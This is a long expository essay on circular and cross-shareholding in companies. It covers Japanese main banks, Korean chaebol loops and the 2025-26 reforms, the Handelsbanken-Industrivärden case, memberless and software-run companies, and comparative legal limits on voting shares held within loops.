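
For companies without such a customer, the economists Masahiko Aoki and Paul Sheard pointed to the main bank, which lent a company the most and usually held some of its shares. The bank left the managers alone while the company did well, but if the company got into trouble, the bank organised the rescue, sent in its own staff and could replace the president. Murphy, who dealt with the Sumitomo group as a banker at Chase, recalls that Sumitomo Bank regularly sent staff to the struggling brewer Asahi, including two who became Asahi's president.

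This raises the question of who supervised the bank. In Sheard's sample of 21 banks, non-financial companies held 58 percent of the shares. According to Weinstein, Sheard thought these holdings let borrowers collectively ensure that the bank did its job as a monitor. The holdings could equally well have protected the bank's managers from everyone else, and the ownership figures don't show which they did.

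The main bank was also a poor substitute for shareholders. A lender wants its loan repaid, so it has strong reason to dismiss a president who is leading the company toward bankruptcy, but little reason to object to one who earns low profits year after year. The bank had even less influence over a company that didn't need to borrow, such as Toyota, which owed nothing to its main bank, Mitsui. On this account, creditors did dismiss managers, but only after serious failure.

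### Were the groups real?

The economist Yoshiro Miwa and the legal scholar J. Mark Ramseyer reject most of this picture and call the main bank a myth. The bank-centred groups, known in Japanese as keiretsu, "do not exist, and never did", they wrote in *The Fable of the Keiretsu, and Other Tales of Japan* (2004). They say a research institute made up the membership lists in the 1950s to sell to Marxist economists looking for monopoly capital, and that Western scholars later took the lists at face value. They had already argued in a Japanese paper on the *Fable of the Keiretsu* (2000) that the standard list merely sorts companies by their largest lender. In *The Fable of the Keiretsu* (2002), they add that cross-shareholdings within the groups were trivial even when the ties were supposedly at their strongest, and that statistical studies based on the lists give unstable results.

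In *A Skeptic's Guide to Miwa and Ramseyer's "The Fable of the Keiretsu"*, Puchniak accepts that Miwa and Ramseyer caught other scholars exaggerating, but objects that a flawed description of something does not prove that it never existed. He also criticizes them for assuming that Japan had a perfectly free market, and for concluding that Japanese firms never did something if standard economic theory cannot explain it.

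Puchniak has the stronger argument, although the ownership figures partly support both sides. Cross-shareholdings among the Mitsui manufacturers were trivial, but the combined 26 percent stake in NEC was not, and four financial companies with the Sumitomo name held most of it. Asahi's two presidents from Sumitomo Bank are evidence that Marxist economists did not simply invent the banks' role, but one brewer cannot show that banks generally rescued and disciplined companies.

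This dispute matters less to the protection of managers than either side's language suggests. A board was safe if enough of its shareholders refused to sell and voted with it, whether or not those shareholders met regularly. The shareholders who defended Koito were grouped around a customer rather than a bank. Most of the listed companies in the 1993 survey, including many that belonged to none of the six groups, believed that friendly shareholders held a majority of their shares.

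## Circular shareholding in Korean family groups

Unlike the zaibatsu families, who lost their companies after the war, the founding families of most large South Korean business groups still control them. These family-controlled groups are called chaebol, and for decades many of the families used circular shareholdings to hold their groups together.

The families at the head of Korean business groups own little of them directly. Seo (2026), in *Conglomerates' Circular Shareholding Loops and Treasury Shares Decline*, reports official figures for the 89 large groups headed by an individual. On average, the families owned 3.5 percent of the shares, while companies in the same group owned 55.5 percent. Other friendly holdings brought the total held by insiders to 61.4 percent. At SK, one of the largest groups, the family's share in 2025 was 0.38 percent, according to Asia Business Daily's *Fair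 Trade Commission Releases Status of Share Ownership* (2025).

### How 12 percent becomes a majority

Suppose a family owns 12 percent of company A. A owns 60 percent of B, B owns 60 percent of C, and C owns 40 percent of A. Outside shareholders own the rest, and each company has assets of 100 apart from its shares in the others.

A elects B's board, and B elects C's. C's managers owe their jobs to this chain, so they vote C's 40 percent of A as the family wishes. The family then commands 52 percent of the votes at A, and through A it controls B and C.

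The ownership equation gives the family's financial claim on the group. A is worth 100 plus 60 percent of B, B is worth 100 plus 60 percent of C, and C is worth 100 plus 40 percent of A. Solving these three equations gives A a value of about 229, so the family's 12 percent stake is worth about 27.5, or 9 percent of the group's 300 in real assets.

| Company | Family's direct stake | Votes the family controls | Family's claim on the company's own assets |
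|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12% | 52% | 14% |
| B | 0% | 60% | 8% |
| C | 0% | 60% | 5% |

If C owned no shares in A, the family would have to hold all 52 percent itself, a stake worth about 102. The loop lets the family control the same assets with roughly a quarter of the capital.

In the invented group, the family's direct stakes in the three companies average 4 percent and the holdings inside the group average 57 percent, much like the Korean averages. But the family's total claim, including what it owns through A, is 9 percent. The regulator's 3.5 percent figure therefore overstates the gap between ownership and control, though the gap is still very wide.

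### A family at the end of the chain

C's managers cast more votes at A than the family does. If they turned against the family and won over holders of another 11 percent of A, they could replace A's board before A used its control of B to dismiss them. The family depends on the managers' loyalty, and usually gets it because it chose them and can replace them.

A Korean ownership loop takes power from outside shareholders and gives it to identifiable people. The managers still have a human principal, though the other shareholders did not choose that principal and cannot remove them. Most Japanese managers had no such principal, except perhaps a main bank in a crisis or a customer like Toyota.

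Korea's *Monopoly Regulation and Fair Trade Act* defines a business group as companies under the de facto control of the "same person", who may be an individual or a company. The Korea Fair Trade Commission, the competition regulator, decides who that is. In 2026 it named Bom Kim, the founder of the online retailer Coupang, as the Coupang group's same person in place of a company. It had found that Kim's brother held a senior role and influenced logistics and delivery policy, according to MLex's *South Korea raises number of large business groups, changes Coupang 'same person'* (2026).

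Board membership would have been a poor guide to control. In 2025 members of the controlling family sat on the boards of only 518 of 2,844 companies in family-controlled groups, according to Asia Business Daily's *Heads Retreat, Boards Rendered Powerless* (2025). Ko and Lee (2025), in *Problems of the Large Business Group Designation System and How to Improve It*, object that naming an individual as a group's controller may entrench one-man rule and makes that person legally responsible regardless of his actual power. This is a fair complaint about groups whose heirs have drifted apart. But without some finding of who controls the companies, the regulator could not tell which ones belong to the same group, so it could not apply its limits on holdings within a group.

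### From two companies to three

Korea's special rules for large groups date from 1987. They covered direct cross-shareholdings long before they covered longer loops, probably because a cross-shareholding is the easiest loop to define and find. It is also the most obvious way to create capital on paper, as when Alder and Birch passed the same 50 back and forth.

A group could avoid the ban on cross-shareholdings by using a third company. If B could not own shares in A, B's subsidiary C could own them instead. As late as 2006, Kim Doo-jin's *A Study of the Regulation of Economic Concentration under the Fair Trade Act* reviewed seven kinds of rule, none of which was a ban on circular shareholding. They included the limit on cross-shareholdings and a ceiling on a company's total investment in others.

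That ban took effect in July 2014. The act defines circular shareholding as "a chain of at least three shareholdings" in which every company owns shares in an affiliate and has an affiliate as a shareholder. A company in a restricted group may not complete such a chain or buy more shares within an existing one. If a merger or a debt restructuring creates a loop, the company has between six months and three years to undo it.

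Lawmakers exempted existing loops, so older groups kept a structure that newer ones could no longer create. When they rewrote the act in December 2020, they added a limit on voting. A group that later grows large enough to join the restricted list may keep its old loops, but its companies may not vote the shares that form them. The limit does not affect Hyundai Motor, which joined the list long before the rewrite.

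Korea's ban on circular shareholdings applies to groups with assets of at least 0.5 percent of the country's gross domestic product. There were 47 of these in 2026, according to MLex. Another 55 smaller groups, with assets of at least 5 trillion won, only have to disclose their circular shareholdings.

### Why the number of loops says little

Lotte, a retail and chemicals group, had tens of thousands of loops before the ban and none by 2024. By then only four groups still had any, down from 14 in July 2014. Those four had 12 loops in total, according to Asia Business Daily's *Group Control with 3.5% Ownership by Family Heads*.

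A year later the official total was 1,435 loops in five groups. Sajo, a food group, had 1,426 of them, Hyundai Motor four, KG and Taekwang two each, and BS one. The total was so high because Sajo had grown large enough to join the disclosure list, not because groups had revived the practice on a large scale.

The 2026 total is 233 circular shareholdings. Sajo cut its number to 220, KG and Taekwang removed theirs, and Hyundai Motor and BS kept theirs. The other eight loops probably belong to groups that joined the list in 2026, since one new group also brought in six cross-shareholdings.

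Counts this large arise because one shareholding can be part of many loops. Suppose A owns shares in ten companies, each of these owns shares in ten others, and all of those own shares in Z, which owns shares in A. The group has 100 loops, and all of them disappear if Z sells its shares in A. Iwai's twelve companies, which each held 5 percent of every other, would have about 119 million loops of three or more companies. If each held 0.1 percent instead, there would be just as many loops, but the group would have about 1 percent of the votes in each company rather than 55 percent.

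The Hyundai Motor group has only four loops, but they run through its main companies. In the best known, the parts maker Hyundai Mobis owns shares in Hyundai Motor, Hyundai Motor owns shares in Kia, and Kia owns shares in Mobis. These four loops probably matter more to who controls Korean industry than all of Sajo's did. A loop's effect depends on how large its stakes are and whether the family would lose its majority without them.

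### What replaced the loops

Many groups reorganised as pyramids with a holding company at the top. Asia Business Daily (2025) reports that 45 of 92 large groups had this structure in 2025, up from eight in 2016. The act allows shareholdings within the pyramid to run only downward, so a subsidiary may not own shares in its parent or in a sister company. A holding company must own at least 50 percent of each subsidiary, or 30 percent if the subsidiary is listed, and the same minimums apply to a subsidiary's stakes in its own subsidiaries.

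The regulator regards pyramids as more transparent than loops, but they don't necessarily give the family a larger claim. If a family owns 30 percent of a holding company that owns 30 percent of a listed subsidiary, which owns 30 percent of another, the family is entitled to 2.7 percent of the last company's assets. The lowest figure in the invented loop was 5 percent. In July 2026 the regulator set out a plan to raise the minimum stake in newly listed subsidiaries to the 50 percent that applies to unlisted ones, as Kim Hyun-gu (2026) reported in *Fair Trade Commission Tightens the Reins on Conglomerates*. If both stakes below the holding company were 50 percent, the family's claim would be 7.5 percent.

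Control inside the groups has tightened since the ban, and removing loops did not require families to own more. *Conglomerate Heads' Control Grows Even as Their Personal Stakes Shrink* (Jung, 2026) reports that in 31 groups between 2015 and 2025, the heads' own average stake fell from 6.1 to 3.9 percent, while the stakes that group companies held rose from 49.4 to 56.8 percent.

Korean family groups can also form cross-shareholdings and circular shareholdings through foreign affiliates, because the bans cover only domestic companies. In 2026, 115 foreign affiliates directly or indirectly owned shares in 88 Korean companies in their own groups. Lotte had 22 of these affiliates, more than any other group. In May 2025, the regulator began investigating whether the metals company Korea Zinc had used a foreign affiliate to complete a circular shareholding, according to Financial News' *Korea Zinc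 'Alleged Illegal Defense of Voting Rights through Overseas Circular Shareholding'* (2025).

The third substitute is the treasury share, a share that a company has bought back from its own shareholders. It carries no vote while the company holds it, but the vote returns when someone else acquires it. If a company has 100 shares, with 30 held by the family's side and 20 by the company itself, the family's side has 30 of the 80 active votes, or 37.5 percent. If the company then swaps its 20 treasury shares for a friendly firm's treasury shares, the family and its ally have 50 of 100 votes. The friendly firm gains a loyal shareholder in the same way.

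The swap creates a cross-shareholding, but the ban does not apply because the two firms belong to different groups. The result is much like a Japanese stable shareholding. Legal 500 describes treasury shares as a widely used defence of control that critics call a regulatory blind spot. Some companies hold a large share of their own stock. In 2026 SK held 24.6 percent and Lotte's holding company held 23.6 percent.

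Treasury shares also helped families set up holding companies. If a company that held 20 percent of its own shares split into a holding company and an operating company, those non-voting shares could give the holding company a 20 percent voting stake in the operating company. A December 2024 rule restricts this, according to the OECD (2025).

### The reforms of 2025 and 2026

Korea then changed its general company law, the Commercial Act, three times in eight months. The first amendment, in July 2025, extended directors' duty of loyalty, previously owed only to the company, to shareholders. It also raised the minimum proportion of independent directors at certain listed companies from a quarter to a third.

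The third amendment, in force since March 6, 2026, requires companies in principle to cancel treasury shares within a year of buying them and gives them 18 months to cancel those they already held, as Ahn explains in *Mandatory Treasury Share Cancellation*. A company can keep treasury shares if its shareholders' meeting agrees. Opponents at a February hearing called the bill a law that "breeds corporate raiders", Financial News' *Enhancing Shareholder Value* (2026) reported. Their concern is reasonable for companies whose controlling family is short of votes, but where the family's side already has a majority, it can probably approve the exception itself.

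Treasury shares still distort the test that determines which companies face stricter rules on dealings that benefit the family. The rules apply if the family owns at least 20 percent of a company's shares, and the total includes treasury shares. If a company holds 20 of its own 100 shares, a family with 18 shares falls below the threshold even though it has 22.5 percent of the votes. In October 2026 the lawmaker Park Hong-bae identified 25 companies that fall below the threshold for this reason, according to Lee (2026), in *Treasury Shares Should Be Excluded from the Private-Benefit Test*.

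The rules on electing directors may prove more important for loops. Since July 2026, the largest shareholder and everyone acting with it have together been limited to 3 percent of the votes when a company elects or removes a member of its audit committee. The second amendment, passed in August 2025, requires listed companies with assets of at least 2 trillion won to elect at least two of these members separately from other directors, up from one. It also stops these companies from opting out of cumulative voting, in which a shareholder gets one vote per share for every open seat and can give them all to one candidate. Both requirements took effect in September 2026.

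If company A were that large and had five directors, the old rules would require a separate election for only one of them, and the family could fill the other four seats with its 52 percent. Under the new rules, the family and C could cast only 3 percent in the election of the two audit committee members, against the outsiders' 48 percent. Cumulative voting would guarantee united outsiders one of the other three seats, giving them a majority of the board.

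Real outsiders are seldom so united. A could also weaken cumulative voting by filling its ordinary seats one at a time, because the method helps a minority only when at least two seats are open. Most Korean companies hold their annual meetings in March, so the first full season under these rules will be in 2027.

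## Who is in control when companies own each other completely

In the Korean groups, a family decides how the companies in the loop vote. Two thought experiments remove the family and every other human owner.

In 1986 the legal theorist Meir Dan-Cohen published a thought experiment about a company that comes to own itself, which Reyes (2021) retells in *Autonomous Corporate Personhood*. Rupert Personless and some partners found the Personless Corporation to make widgets. It hires staff, opens factories and sells shares to the public, and professional managers take over when the founders retire. Eventually the company buys back all its shares, dismisses all its employees and hands management to computers. It continues to give to local charities and support political candidates who favour its business. Dan-Cohen argued that the company's legal status would hardly change. It could still own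 property and enforce contracts, and would still have to honour them.

Dan-Cohen wanted to show how little a large company resembles a person. He preferred to compare companies to intelligent machines, because this draws attention to how they are organised. The legal scholar Elizabeth Pollman objected in 2011 that a company with no human involvement seems implausible. By 2021, Reyes thought that blockchain and machine learning had made something close to it possible.

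Iwai reached the same conclusion in a different way. Before his example of twelve companies with small stakes, he imagined two companies that each hold a majority of the other's shares. Each company then indirectly owns itself, and he described the pair as "free from the control of any human beings".

The Personless Corporation has no shareholders left, but companies A and B may still have outside shareholders, who have lost control but kept their claim on the assets. They would lose that claim too only if the loop of ownership were fully closed.

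### Both person and property

Iwai starts with the example of a shareholder who takes a gadget from the company's factory. This is theft, because the shareholder owns part of the company but the gadget belongs to the company itself. A corporation therefore involves two layers of ownership. The shareholders own the company as a thing, and the company, as a legal person, owns the factory.

Langlois also thinks that a legal person can have owners, and cites the British judge Lord Millett, who in 2003 described a company as both a legal person and a thing that its shareholders own. The remark was probably not part of the court's decision, so it settles little as law, but it shows that a senior judge found nothing odd in a company being both.

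Iwai thought that either half of a company, the thing or the person, could in practice disappear. If one investor holds a majority of the shares, the company becomes little more than the property of that investor, who can replace its managers or close it and sell its assets. If a company instead holds a majority of its own shares, no outsider can treat it as a thing, and only the person remains. Many countries either forbid companies to buy back their own shares or cancel the votes of shares they have bought back, so a company mostly cannot do this directly and needs a partner.

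Other writers had already noticed the possibility but described it differently. Dan-Cohen called such a company "ownerless", and the legal scholar Alfred Conard called it "holderless". Martin Wolff, writing in 1938, compared it to a foundation, which has assets and a purpose but no owners. Iwai objected that a corporation is always a thing in law, so it must have an owner, which in this case is the company itself. He concluded that Dan-Cohen's personless corporation is the most "personified" one the law allows.

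This is partly a dispute about words, but it bears on who can vote. Nobody could vote at the Personless Corporation once it had bought back all its shares, so "ownerless" describes it well. In a loop, B does hold shares in A, and somebody has to cast the votes on those shares unless the law takes them away. Iwai's description fits that case better. Wolff's comparison to a foundation captures what both cases mean for the public, except that a foundation normally has a stated purpose, and in Switzerland a public authority permanently supervises it, while a loop needs neither a purpose nor a supervisor.

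### Who acts for a company that owns itself

Iwai did not believe that a company could have a will of its own. He repeatedly pointed out that a corporation can act only through human beings, so when A and B become free from their shareholders' control, their managers gain that freedom.

He saw a danger in this even when managers are honest, because people who regularly act in a company's name may come to treat its powers as their own. A contract cannot restrain them either. A bonus plan, for example, is supposed to align managers with the company's interest, but at a company that owns itself the managers would negotiate the plan with themselves.

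Iwai expected such a company to pursue its own survival and growth. Much of a firm's value lies in skills and working relationships that its staff have built together. Nobody can sell these separately, and they lose most of their value if the organisation breaks up, so managers and long-serving employees share an interest in keeping it going. Iwai (2025) still held in *What is a Business Corporation?* that the legal concept of the corporation explains why some companies are run for shareholders and others more for their own organisation.

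All this assumes human managers. If computers make the decisions, as at the Personless Corporation, the managers' power passes to the computers. Iwai expected the firm to seek survival and growth because it had people whose careers depended on it, and that reason no longer applies. Without such people, the company's goals would depend on its systems, and might be growth or something nobody intended. Anyone able to reprogram those systems could also control the company without owning shares, so the share register would not show who was in control.

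### German banks at their own meetings

German banks came close to voting on their own management even without circular ownership. Many private investors left their shares with a bank, which could vote them by proxy. *Institutionelle Anleger und Publikumsgesellschaft* (Baums and Fraune, 1994) examines the shareholdings and voting of banks, insurers and funds. Banks and insurers voted large blocks at one another's shareholder meetings, and banks also voted at their own.

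Proxies carry more weight when fewer shareholders vote. Suppose a bank's customers have deposited 30 of its 100 shares with it, and only 60 shares are represented at its annual meeting. The bank then casts half of the votes. If a friendly insurer holds another 5 shares, the two have a secure majority without the bank spending anything on its own shares. Customers could tell the bank how to vote their shares, and German law required them to do so for the bank's own meeting, but the bank could recommend which instructions to give.

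Boehmer found that proxies and board seats gave German banks control of a much larger fraction of the votes than of the cash-flow rights. The banks also typically lent a company more money than they had invested in its shares, so it was unclear whether they used their votes to benefit shareholders or to protect their loans.

The direct holdings have since become small. Baums (2019) reports that in February 2018 German banks and other financial institutions held 5.9 percent of the shares in listed German companies, and insurers held 0.6 percent. Foreign investors held more than 53 percent.

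### Handelsbanken and Industrivärden

Sweden had real ownership loops, and the managers of the firms in them were unusually independent. The economist Högfeldt reproduces a table that names the controlling owner of each of the 25 largest Swedish industrial firms in 1990. For many firms, that owner is the Wallenberg family. For the carmaker Volvo and the builder Skanska, the table lists the "Volvo-Skanska Cross-Shareholding" and classes both firms as run by managers independent of owners. Volvo, Skanska and the engineering company Sandvik had built these holdings to fend off hostile takeovers.

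The longest-lasting example began with Svenska Handelsbanken, a Swedish bank that Högfeldt describes as controlled by its own managers. A 1934 law stopped Swedish banks from owning shares directly, but a few years later the government let them move their shares into separate holding companies. Handelsbanken set up Industrivärden for this purpose in 1944. By 2015 Industrivärden was one of the bank's two largest shareholders, according to Euromoney's *Scandinavia*, and it also owned a large part of SCA, a forestry and paper company.

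Both companies had votes in Industrivärden in return. Handelsbanken and its related foundations had about 35 percent and SCA another 17 percent, according to Swedish Market Economy (2015), a blog that reposts Swedish press reports in English. Together they had 52 percent, enough to outvote all other shareholders combined. Most of these holdings were indirect. A statement by Industrivärden (2015) lists both companies' pension foundations and several research foundations among its principal owners. Pension foundations hold money for retired employees, but the managers' critics treated their votes as part of the same block.

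The same few people also sat on several of the boards. Sverker Martin-Löf chaired Industrivärden and SCA and was widely ranked as the most powerful man in Swedish industry. Anders Nyrén was Industrivärden's chief executive and chaired Handelsbanken, whose chief executive was Pär Boman.

The newspaper Svenska Dagbladet then reported that executives had used company jets excessively and taken their families on business trips, including one to the 2012 Olympics in London. On one hunting trip, according to Manifest, a participant sent a jet back to Stockholm for a forgotten wallet. Martin-Löf called the criticism unfounded. But Boman said SCA needed further investigation even after two audit reports, which enraged Martin-Löf and Nyrén.

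On January 22, 2015, Martin-Löf announced that he would give up his board seats. Industrivärden promised that senior executives of the companies it invested in would no longer sit on its board. Its first succession plan mostly moved the same people around. Nyrén would chair Industrivärden, and Boman would chair both Handelsbanken and SCA, the two companies behind the 52 percent. Manifest called this "not a clear out". Later that year Nyrén left as well, and the investor Fredrik Lundberg became Industrivärden's chairman instead, as The Local reported.

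SCA sold shares in Industrivärden in 2015, and Handelsbanken sold in 2016. Lundberg's investment company bought Industrivärden shares for nearly 1.4 billion kronor, and he privately bought about 600 million kronor's worth more. "Yes, cross-ownership is disappearing now," he said, as translated by Swedish Market Economy (2016). Industrivärden's *Ownership structure* (2026) lists his investment company with 26.5 percent of the votes on March 31, 2026. Handelsbanken is not among the 15 holders listed, but the bank-related Wallander and Hedelius foundation and the pension foundations of SCA and Essity, a company that split off from SCA, still have about 18 percent between them.

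Outside shareholders did not vote Martin-Löf out, and could not have done so with 52 percent of the votes against them. He was forced out by embarrassment and a quarrel among insiders. This is good evidence that managers in a loop can be removed, but it took very visible misconduct. Merely mediocre managers would have attracted much less press coverage.

### Can a company have no members at all?

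German lawyers have debated the *Keinmann-GmbH*, or "no-man company", since 1915. A GmbH is the ordinary German private company, which one person has been able to found alone since 1980. A GmbH with only one member can become a no-man company by buying or inheriting that member's shares. This has had little importance in practice, but Bayern, Burri and colleagues review the debate in *Company Law and Autonomous Systems* because software could give such companies a new use.

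Max Hachenburg, who opened the debate, thought that a memberless company could continue indefinitely. At the other extreme, some lawyers hold that such a company is illegal and that any transaction creating one is void. That view is awkward when a company inherits its own shares, since nobody has done anything wrong. Most take a middle position, that the company exists for a time but must then dissolve. They disagree about whether dissolution starts automatically or somebody has to start it.

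Opponents of permanently memberless companies have three main arguments. One is that a company is by nature an association of members, which more or less assumes the conclusion. Another is that founders could use such companies to evade the law on foundations. The most practical is that a company without members has no working body to make its decisions.

Bayern and colleagues reply that software can make decisions, which makes this last objection much weaker. That is true for the daily running of the business, but members also choose the directors and remove bad ones. Software may run a company well, but that does not provide anyone who can remove it. German law also requires a GmbH's directors to be natural persons.

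In a fully closed loop, each company formally has members, which are the other companies, but this is not enough under Swiss law. A Swiss company may not own all its own shares, because it cannot vote them and nobody would be left to vote at the annual meeting. Bayern and colleagues explain that the same reasoning rules out a circle in which a subsidiary owns all of its parent's shares.

### How free the managers would be

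Iwai relied on the courts to restrain uncontrolled managers. Directors owe their company duties of care and loyalty, which forbid them to enrich themselves at its expense, and he thought these duties should be mandatory because managers would otherwise bargain them away. But somebody has to bring the case, normally the company, acting through its managers, or a shareholder acting on the company's behalf. In a fully closed loop every shareholder is another member of the group, so there is no outside shareholder to sue. Judges are also reluctant to second-guess business decisions, and Iwai complained that Japanese courts had been particularly lenient.

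Creditors have a stronger position, but mainly when a company is in trouble, as with the Japanese main banks. If the company defaults, its lenders in effect gain control of its assets, whoever holds the shares.

Regulators can act without a shareholder's complaint. In 2015 Sweden's financial regulator, Finansinspektionen, examined how well Handelsbanken followed the rules against money laundering, and the bank's friendly shareholders could not vote to stop the inquiry. But a regulator enforces particular laws, so it will not dismiss managers for wasting money that outside shareholders might have received. Auditors are supposed to look more widely, but Board Agenda reports that some in the Swedish case had joined what the shareholders' association called "dubious hunting parties".

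Employees can have formal power too. In German stock corporations with more than 2,000 employees, staff and union representatives fill half of the supervisory board, which oversees the managers. If such companies owned each other in a loop, their boards would still include members whom the shareholders had not chosen, though these members would not be a majority. This check disappears if the company dismisses its staff, as the Personless Corporation did.

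That leaves the other managers to keep a company's president in check. Iwai's example is Mitsukoshi, a department store in the Mitsui group. Its autocratic president had become a scandal by 1982, and a former president of Mitsui Bank who sat on the store's board led the move to dismiss him and save the group's reputation. Iwai admitted that we can't tell from one case how often this works.

Based on the arithmetic, control seems to depend on the number of companies. If there are two, Alder and Birch, and each owns 51 percent of the other, Alder's managers can replace Birch's board with their own allies. The new board then votes Birch's 51 percent of Alder in favour of Alder's managers. Birch's old managers have lost their jobs and can no longer use those votes to retaliate. Whichever side acts first controls both companies, so neither set of managers is safe unless it trusts the other.

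Managers in Iwai's group of twelve are much safer from removal. The other eleven companies hold 55 percent of each member, and any ten of them hold exactly half, which is not a majority. Without help from outside shareholders, all eleven would have to agree to remove a manager, so a single company could keep a bad manager in place.

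## Legal limits on voting shares held in a loop

Two companies that each own 51 percent of the other can protect their managers only if the law lets them vote those shares, and many company laws don't. A British subsidiary generally may not own shares in its parent, while a Delaware subsidiary may own them but not vote them. Both rules apply to majority stakes, so neither would affect Iwai's twelve companies, which each own 5 percent of each of the others.

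### Protecting creditors and stopping self-election

One aim of these rules is to protect creditors from capital that exists only on paper. Suppose a company has 100 in cash and owes a bank 60. It puts 50 into a new subsidiary, which spends the money buying the parent's shares from their owners. The parent's books may still show a subsidiary worth 50, but the subsidiary owns only shares in the parent. If the parent closes, those shares are worthless and the bank recovers only 50 of its 60.

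The other aim is to stop directors from using the company's money to elect themselves. Bayern (2019), in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?*, explains that the shares Delaware's rule bars from voting would otherwise entrench the existing board.

Cancelling a subsidiary's votes stops the self-election but does not help the bank. Banning the subsidiary from owning the shares deals with both problems, but the ban needs exceptions for harmless holdings, such as shares that a stockbroking subsidiary trades in the ordinary course of business.

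### Britain's ban on holding a parent's shares

Under section 136 of Britain's *Companies Act 2006*, a company "cannot be a member of a company that is its holding company", and any transfer of the holding company's shares to a subsidiary is void. The Act treats a company as a subsidiary if another company holds a majority of its votes, is a member that can appoint or remove most of its board, or is a member that controls a majority of its votes through an agreement with other members. A subsidiary's subsidiary counts too, so adding a company to the chain does not avoid the ban. The ban also covers shares held in a nominee's name. Ireland's *Companies Act 2014* has much the same ban.

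Alder and Birch each own 40 percent of the other. Under the British rule, both may vote their shares because neither is the other's subsidiary. If Alder buys another 11 percent of Birch, Birch becomes its subsidiary. Birch may keep its Alder shares, which it acquired lawfully, but it can no longer vote them. The small investors' 60 shares then carry all the votes at Alder, and Alder controls Birch, so the loop has become a pyramid with the small investors at the top. Managers who want the loop to protect them therefore have a reason to keep each company's holding short of a majority.

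The ban also exempts trustees, so a subsidiary may hold its parent's shares as trustee of the group's pension scheme, even if the employer would receive any surplus left after paying the pensions. Delaware has a similar exception. Section 160, as published by FindLaw, preserves a corporation's right to vote even its own stock when it holds that stock in a fiduciary capacity. Trustees have to act for the pensioners, but the Swedish critics who counted pension foundations among Industrivärden's friendly shareholders doubted that this duty made much difference to how the foundations voted.

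### Delaware's cancelled votes and *Speiser v. Baker*

Delaware's section 160(c) bars a corporation from voting its own shares. The ban also covers its shares held by a second corporation if the first holds, "directly or indirectly", a majority of the shares entitled to vote for the second one's directors. Shares under the ban don't count towards a quorum either. Bayern notes that the typical statute for limited liability companies has no such rule.

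In *Speiser v. Baker* (1987), the Delaware Court of Chancery considered two companies arranged so that this wording seemed not to apply. Health Med owned 42 percent of Health Chem, the public 40 percent, Marvin Speiser 10 percent and Leon Baker 8 percent. According to Quimbee's *Speiser v. Baker*, Health Chem held, through a subsidiary, preferred stock that represented 95 percent of Health Med's equity but only 9 percent of its votes. Speiser and Baker each owned half of Health Med's common stock, which carried the rest of the votes.

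As long as the two men agreed, they controlled 60 percent of the votes at Health Chem. Under the ownership equation, they had a claim on only a third of Health Chem's own assets, and the public had a claim on the rest. Health Chem's subsidiary could have converted its preferred stock into common stock at any time and gained 95 percent of Health Med's votes. Section 160(c) would then plainly have barred Health Med from voting its 42 percent stake in Health Chem, so the two men had a strong reason to leave the stock unconverted.

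They later fell out, and Speiser asked the court to order an annual meeting of Health Med. The court also considered whether Health Med could vote its Health Chem shares. Chancellor William Allen accepted that the wording of the clause on majority holdings did not cover these shares, because Health Chem had only 9 percent of Health Med's votes. But he looked to the statute's purpose and concluded that the shares in substance belonged to Health Chem, so nobody could vote them.

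Without Health Med's votes, the public had 40 of the remaining 58, or 69 percent, which is close to its two-thirds share of the assets. The decision shows that a court can look past the form of a loop. But Health Chem held nearly all of Health Med's equity, and a court would have to be much bolder to find that shares belong to a company with a 40 percent stake in their holder, let alone 5 percent.

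Section 160(c) has a further problem when two companies each own a majority of the other. If Alder and Birch each own 51 percent of the other, Birch loses its votes at Alder because Alder holds a majority of the shares entitled to vote at Birch. By the same rule, Alder loses its votes at Birch. But then Alder no longer holds a majority of the shares entitled to vote at Birch, so the reason for cancelling Birch's votes disappears.

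In Delaware litigation over the Best Lock companies, the plaintiffs proposed that when companies form a circle of majority holdings, every share one member holds in another should lose its vote. This rule fits the statute's purpose best, and it would let the holders of the other 49 percent elect every board. But in a fully closed loop, it would leave nobody to vote. Delaware directors stay in office until their successors are elected, so the existing directors would remain unless a court intervened.

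### Rules for smaller stakes

Japan, Korea, Germany and France have separate rules for subsidiaries, but they also act on stakes well below a majority.

Japan's Companies Act bars a shareholder from voting its shares in a company if that company and its subsidiaries hold a quarter or more of the votes in the shareholder. If Alder has 25 percent of Birch's votes, Birch can't vote its Alder shares, because Alder's managers might influence how Birch votes. Korea's Commercial Act has a similar rule that applies above 10 percent.

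The German Stock Corporation Act restricts voting in cross-shareholdings only when each of two companies owns more than a quarter of the other. Each may then generally vote no more than a quarter of the other's shares, though a company that reports its stake before learning of the other's is exempt. At a listed company, a holder that knows the stakes are mutual may not vote in supervisory board elections. Allianz and Munich Re each held 25 percent of the other in 1998, probably to avoid these restrictions.

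If one company holds more than 10 percent of a second, French law bars the second from owning shares in the first. If each already owns shares in the other and they cannot agree on a solution, the company with the smaller stake must sell it. If the stakes are equal, each company must reduce its stake to 10 percent.

The lowest threshold is in section 20 of the US Investment Company Act of 1940, which governs mutual funds and similar companies. Under that section, cross-ownership exists when two companies each own more than 3 percent of the other's voting securities. Circular ownership exists in a group of three or more companies when each owns more than 3 percent of another member's voting securities and has more than 3 percent of its own held by another member. A registered investment company may not knowingly buy voting securities if either kind of ownership exists or would result. A company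 that discovers such a loop after a purchase has a year to undo it.

All these rules apply to individual stakes, so a group of companies can avoid them by adding members. The last column of the table gives the smallest number of companies in a group where the other members together could hold a majority of each company while every stake stays within the limit.

| Rule | Stake that triggers it | Effect on Alder and Birch at 40% each | Smallest closed loop outside it |
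|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, section 136 | Majority of votes, or control of the board | None | 3 companies |
| Delaware, section 160(c) | Majority of voting shares | None | 3 companies |
| Germany | More than 25% in both directions | 25 votes each, and none in elections to a listed company's supervisory board | 4 companies |
| Japan | 25% or more | Both lose all 40 votes | 4 companies |
| France | More than 10% | Both must sell down to 10% | 7 companies |
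| Korea, Commercial Act | More than 10% | Both lose all 40 votes | 7 companies |
| US investment companies | More than 3% | A fund could not buy the shares | 18 companies |

### Twelve companies at 5 percent

Section 20 is the only rule in the table that would apply to Iwai's twelve companies, and only if they were investment companies, which they might be. A company that holds securities as a business can fall under the 1940 act if investment securities make up more than 40 percent of its total assets, excluding cash and government bonds. Each of the twelve has assets of its own worth 100 and shares in the other eleven worth about 122. If it has no debts, those shares are 55 percent of its assets. For identical companies without debts, this percentage always equals the fraction of each company held inside the group, so any closed loop of this kind would exceed 40 percent.

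A company is exempt if it can show that it is mainly an ordinary business, such as a manufacturer or a retailer. The twelve might well qualify, but companies that did little except own one another would not. The larger group of fifty-two companies, with stakes of 1 percent, would be below the 3 percent line in any case, though the act's separate limits on how much investment companies may invest in one another would probably rule out the arrangement.

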